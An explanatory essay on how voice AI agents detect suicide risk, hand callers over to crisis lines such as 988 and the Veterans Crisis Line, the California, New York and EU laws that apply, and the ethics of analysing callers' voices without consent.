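Simulated calls can test for this before an agent talks to the public. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) includes a simulated welfare callback, in which an agent rings someone back to check on them. The automated caller has a hidden condition and keeps talking only while the agent asks concrete questions about safety, injuries, location or what help the person needs. The call ends when the agent signs off. In another scenario, a bank customer keeps authorising a transfer aloud and may not reveal being under pressure unless the script allows it. An agent that relied only on the words would accept that customer's consent as genuine. A similar test for suicide risk could have the caller say "I'm fine" in a shaking voice and count how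 many agents ask another question before hanging up.

### Handing a caller over to a person

If a caller tells an insurer's telephone agent that they have taken an overdose, the agent has to recognise the statement, confirm it, keep the caller on the line, connect them to someone who can help and, if the caller cannot get help themselves, give rescuers a way to find them. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones have worked.

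AI systems can miss danger even when testers deliberately include it in the conversation. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two psychotherapists acted out 12 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts or substance use with an AI therapist avatar. Independent raters found problematic responses in 29% of the conversations and highly critical ones in 12.5%. A main concern was that the avatar did not adequately recognise risk. If both therapists played every scenario, these percentages correspond to 7 and 3 of 24 conversations, so the true rates are very uncertain.

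An agent can confirm a risk by asking a direct question, or a human can review the alarm. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that takes the second approach, passing cases to clinicians. Clairity's makers told the juvenile court to give a suicide questionnaire to everyone the app rated at medium or high risk. A court official asked why she should not start with the questionnaire. She had a good point for people willing to answer, because the voice test only added a stage at which someone could be missed.

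Results can also change before they reach the person who has to act on them. When the Cincinnati Enquirer's reporter paid $180 for a Clairity assessment, a therapist told her the software had found anxiety, but the company later told her the software had found nothing.

The same reporter's experience shows how hard it is to keep someone on the line. The company had promised a therapist with no waiting, but the video link loaded for 15 minutes, and the therapist who eventually answered the telephone did not know why she was calling and put her on hold. She was in no danger, but someone who was might have given up. Software can also end the conversation itself. For *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, Hepburn typed or spoke explicit suicidal statements to several chatbots. Character.AI stopped the conversation and showed a pop-up that led to help only after several clicks. ChatGPT's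 voice mode kept talking and recommended a crisis hotline, but gave no number.

Callers to 988 first choose a service from a menu, and the system sends them to a centre in their state. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call normally moves to a national backup centre, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Callers who choose the Spanish-language service have no such limit, because the backup centres work only in English. An AI agent that transferred a caller and hung up would leave them to deal with the menu and the wait alone. It would be safer for the agent to stay on the line until a counsellor spoke, and to pass on what the caller had already disclosed so that they did not have to repeat it.

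The Veterans Crisis Line has specially trained staff for people who call very often or are abusive. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) identifies call routing as a problem because these callers can reach staff without that training. An AI agent that transfers angry or repeat callers could make this problem worse.

Callers are hardest to locate when they can no longer speak. Mobile networks now send 988 an approximate location, precise enough to choose a local centre but deliberately too vague to identify an address. When that location is missing, 988 routes the call using the area code and next three digits of the phone number. If an AI company forwards a call through its own equipment, the call might carry the company's number and reach a centre in the wrong state. An agent should therefore ask "Where are you right now?" early, while the caller can still answer.

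Once a crisis is detected, people have to respond. At the Veterans Crisis Line, a counsellor who believes that someone is in imminent danger sends a request to a staff assistant, who contacts the local emergency services and follows the rescue until it ends. The VA inspector general's *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026) reports 60,551 such dispatches in the year to September 2025, or about 166 a day. In another 11,450 cases, the caller agreed to go to a hospital or clinic, and an assistant checked that they had arrived.

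The inspectors found that each request went only to the team attached to the counsellor, so one team could be overloaded while another had little to do. There were also too few assistants at weekends. Staff knew of no rescue that had been late as a result, and the line merged the teams in January 2026. The finding still matters for any AI service that plans to send more people to crisis lines, because if its classifier raises many false alarms, they will take up assistants' time that dying callers need.

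### Laws on crisis protocols and emotion recognition

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for suicidal statements, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes systems used only for customer service. It also excludes a stand-alone smart speaker with a voice assistant if the device neither sustains a relationship nor produces output likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers and plays music is therefore exempt, even if its owner tells it that they want to die. A newer speaker that remembers earlier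 conversations and chats about the owner's day would probably not be exempt. The smart speaker exemption does not cover ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone, because an app is not a stand-alone device.

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service when the system detects them. It too exempts customer-service systems. An insurer's telephone agent, which may have no better instruction than the one in *CompliBench*, can therefore fall outside both laws.

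Both laws depend on what the user expresses, but neither specifies whether sobbing or a slurred voice counts. A company could argue that checking only the transcript is enough to comply. Under that reading, a person would also get no referral if the speech recogniser garbled their words.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has since 2 February 2025 banned AI in workplaces and schools that infers people's emotions from biometric data, which can include the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception is narrow under the European Commission's guidelines, which list software for detecting depression in schools as an example of a prohibited use. A European school would therefore have difficulty justifying an app like Clairity.

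The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers a helpline's counsellors but not its callers. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have also had to inform the people exposed to it. Stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most emotion recognition that is not banned, were originally due to apply from the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Detecting a whisper or a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition under the Act unless the system infers how the person feels. An assistant could therefore turn up its microphone for a whispering caller without performing emotion recognition, but labelling the caller "fearful" would count.

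### Consent to voice analysis

A duty to tell people that their voice is being analyzed is weaker than a duty to get their consent. Every participant in the study by Mazur and colleagues agreed to the analysis and received five dollars. But in its slides for the FDA, Kintsugi described the commercial version as "invisible to the patient", running quietly in the background of a medical call.

There is a reasonable case for analysing callers' voices without asking for consent on every call. Human counsellors already listen to a caller's tone without asking permission, which is generally accepted. Asking for consent at the start of a crisis call delays help and may scare off someone who was already unsure about calling. People who hide suicidal thoughts might also be the most likely to refuse, so the analysis would miss the people it is meant to identify.

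The comparison with a counsellor is weaker than it seems, because a counsellor's impression usually ends with the call, whereas software produces a score that an organisation can store, combine with other records and pass on. Hart notes that employers or insurers could misuse Kintsugi's software now that it is freely available. Chang told him that underuse was the more realistic risk, since the organisations with the strongest motive to abuse the software face the highest barriers to using it. That may be true of a large insurer that has to worry about lawyers and regulators, but a small company can download the software without needing permission.

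Hidden analysis also prevents people from correcting mistakes. If four in five positive results are wrong, as in the calculation for ordinary patients, many people could have suspected depression added to their records without knowing they had been tested. The consequences can also go beyond a record, since an emergency dispatch from the Veterans Crisis Line means a visit from the police. A social work researcher asked the Cincinnati Enquirer whether it would be ethical to force treatment on someone who had never mentioned suicide, based only on an algorithm. It would not be, because current voice classifiers are not accurate enough. Asking the person directly would be more respectful and produce better evidence.

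Parents had to consent before their children could take part in the early research on Clairity, but an ethicist told the newspaper that parents desperate for help would sign whatever they were given. The children also differed from the people whose speech had trained the software, since at least 74% of participants were white in three of the four studies that reported race. Parents would have needed to know about this difference to weigh the risk it posed.

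A service can avoid much of the conflict by separating what it does during a call from what it keeps afterwards. Using a caller's sobbing to decide whether to ask "Are you safe?" requires no stored score and does little harm if the software is wrong. Keeping the recording, training a model on it or adding a risk level to a medical record serves the organisation as well as the caller, and can wait until the caller is calm enough to agree or refuse. A consumer assistant could ask for consent even earlier, when someone first sets up the voice mode. A helpline can't do that with a first-time caller, so it would have to explain the live analysis in a sentence and let the caller turn it off and stay on the line with the counsellor.
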